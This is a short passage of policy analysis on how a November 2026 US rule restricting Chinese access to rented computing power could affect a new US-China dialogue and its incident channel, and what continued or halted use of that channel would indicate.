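The rule on rented computing power, which took effect in November 2026, makes the relationship harder to manage because it restricts something Chinese companies badly need and came less than two months after the two governments announced their dialogue. If China keeps using the incident channel anyway, that would be good evidence that the two countries can cooperate on accidents while competing over chips. If it stops, the timing would suggest that the new rule was the cause, although a dispute over Taiwan or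 tariffs could have the same effect.
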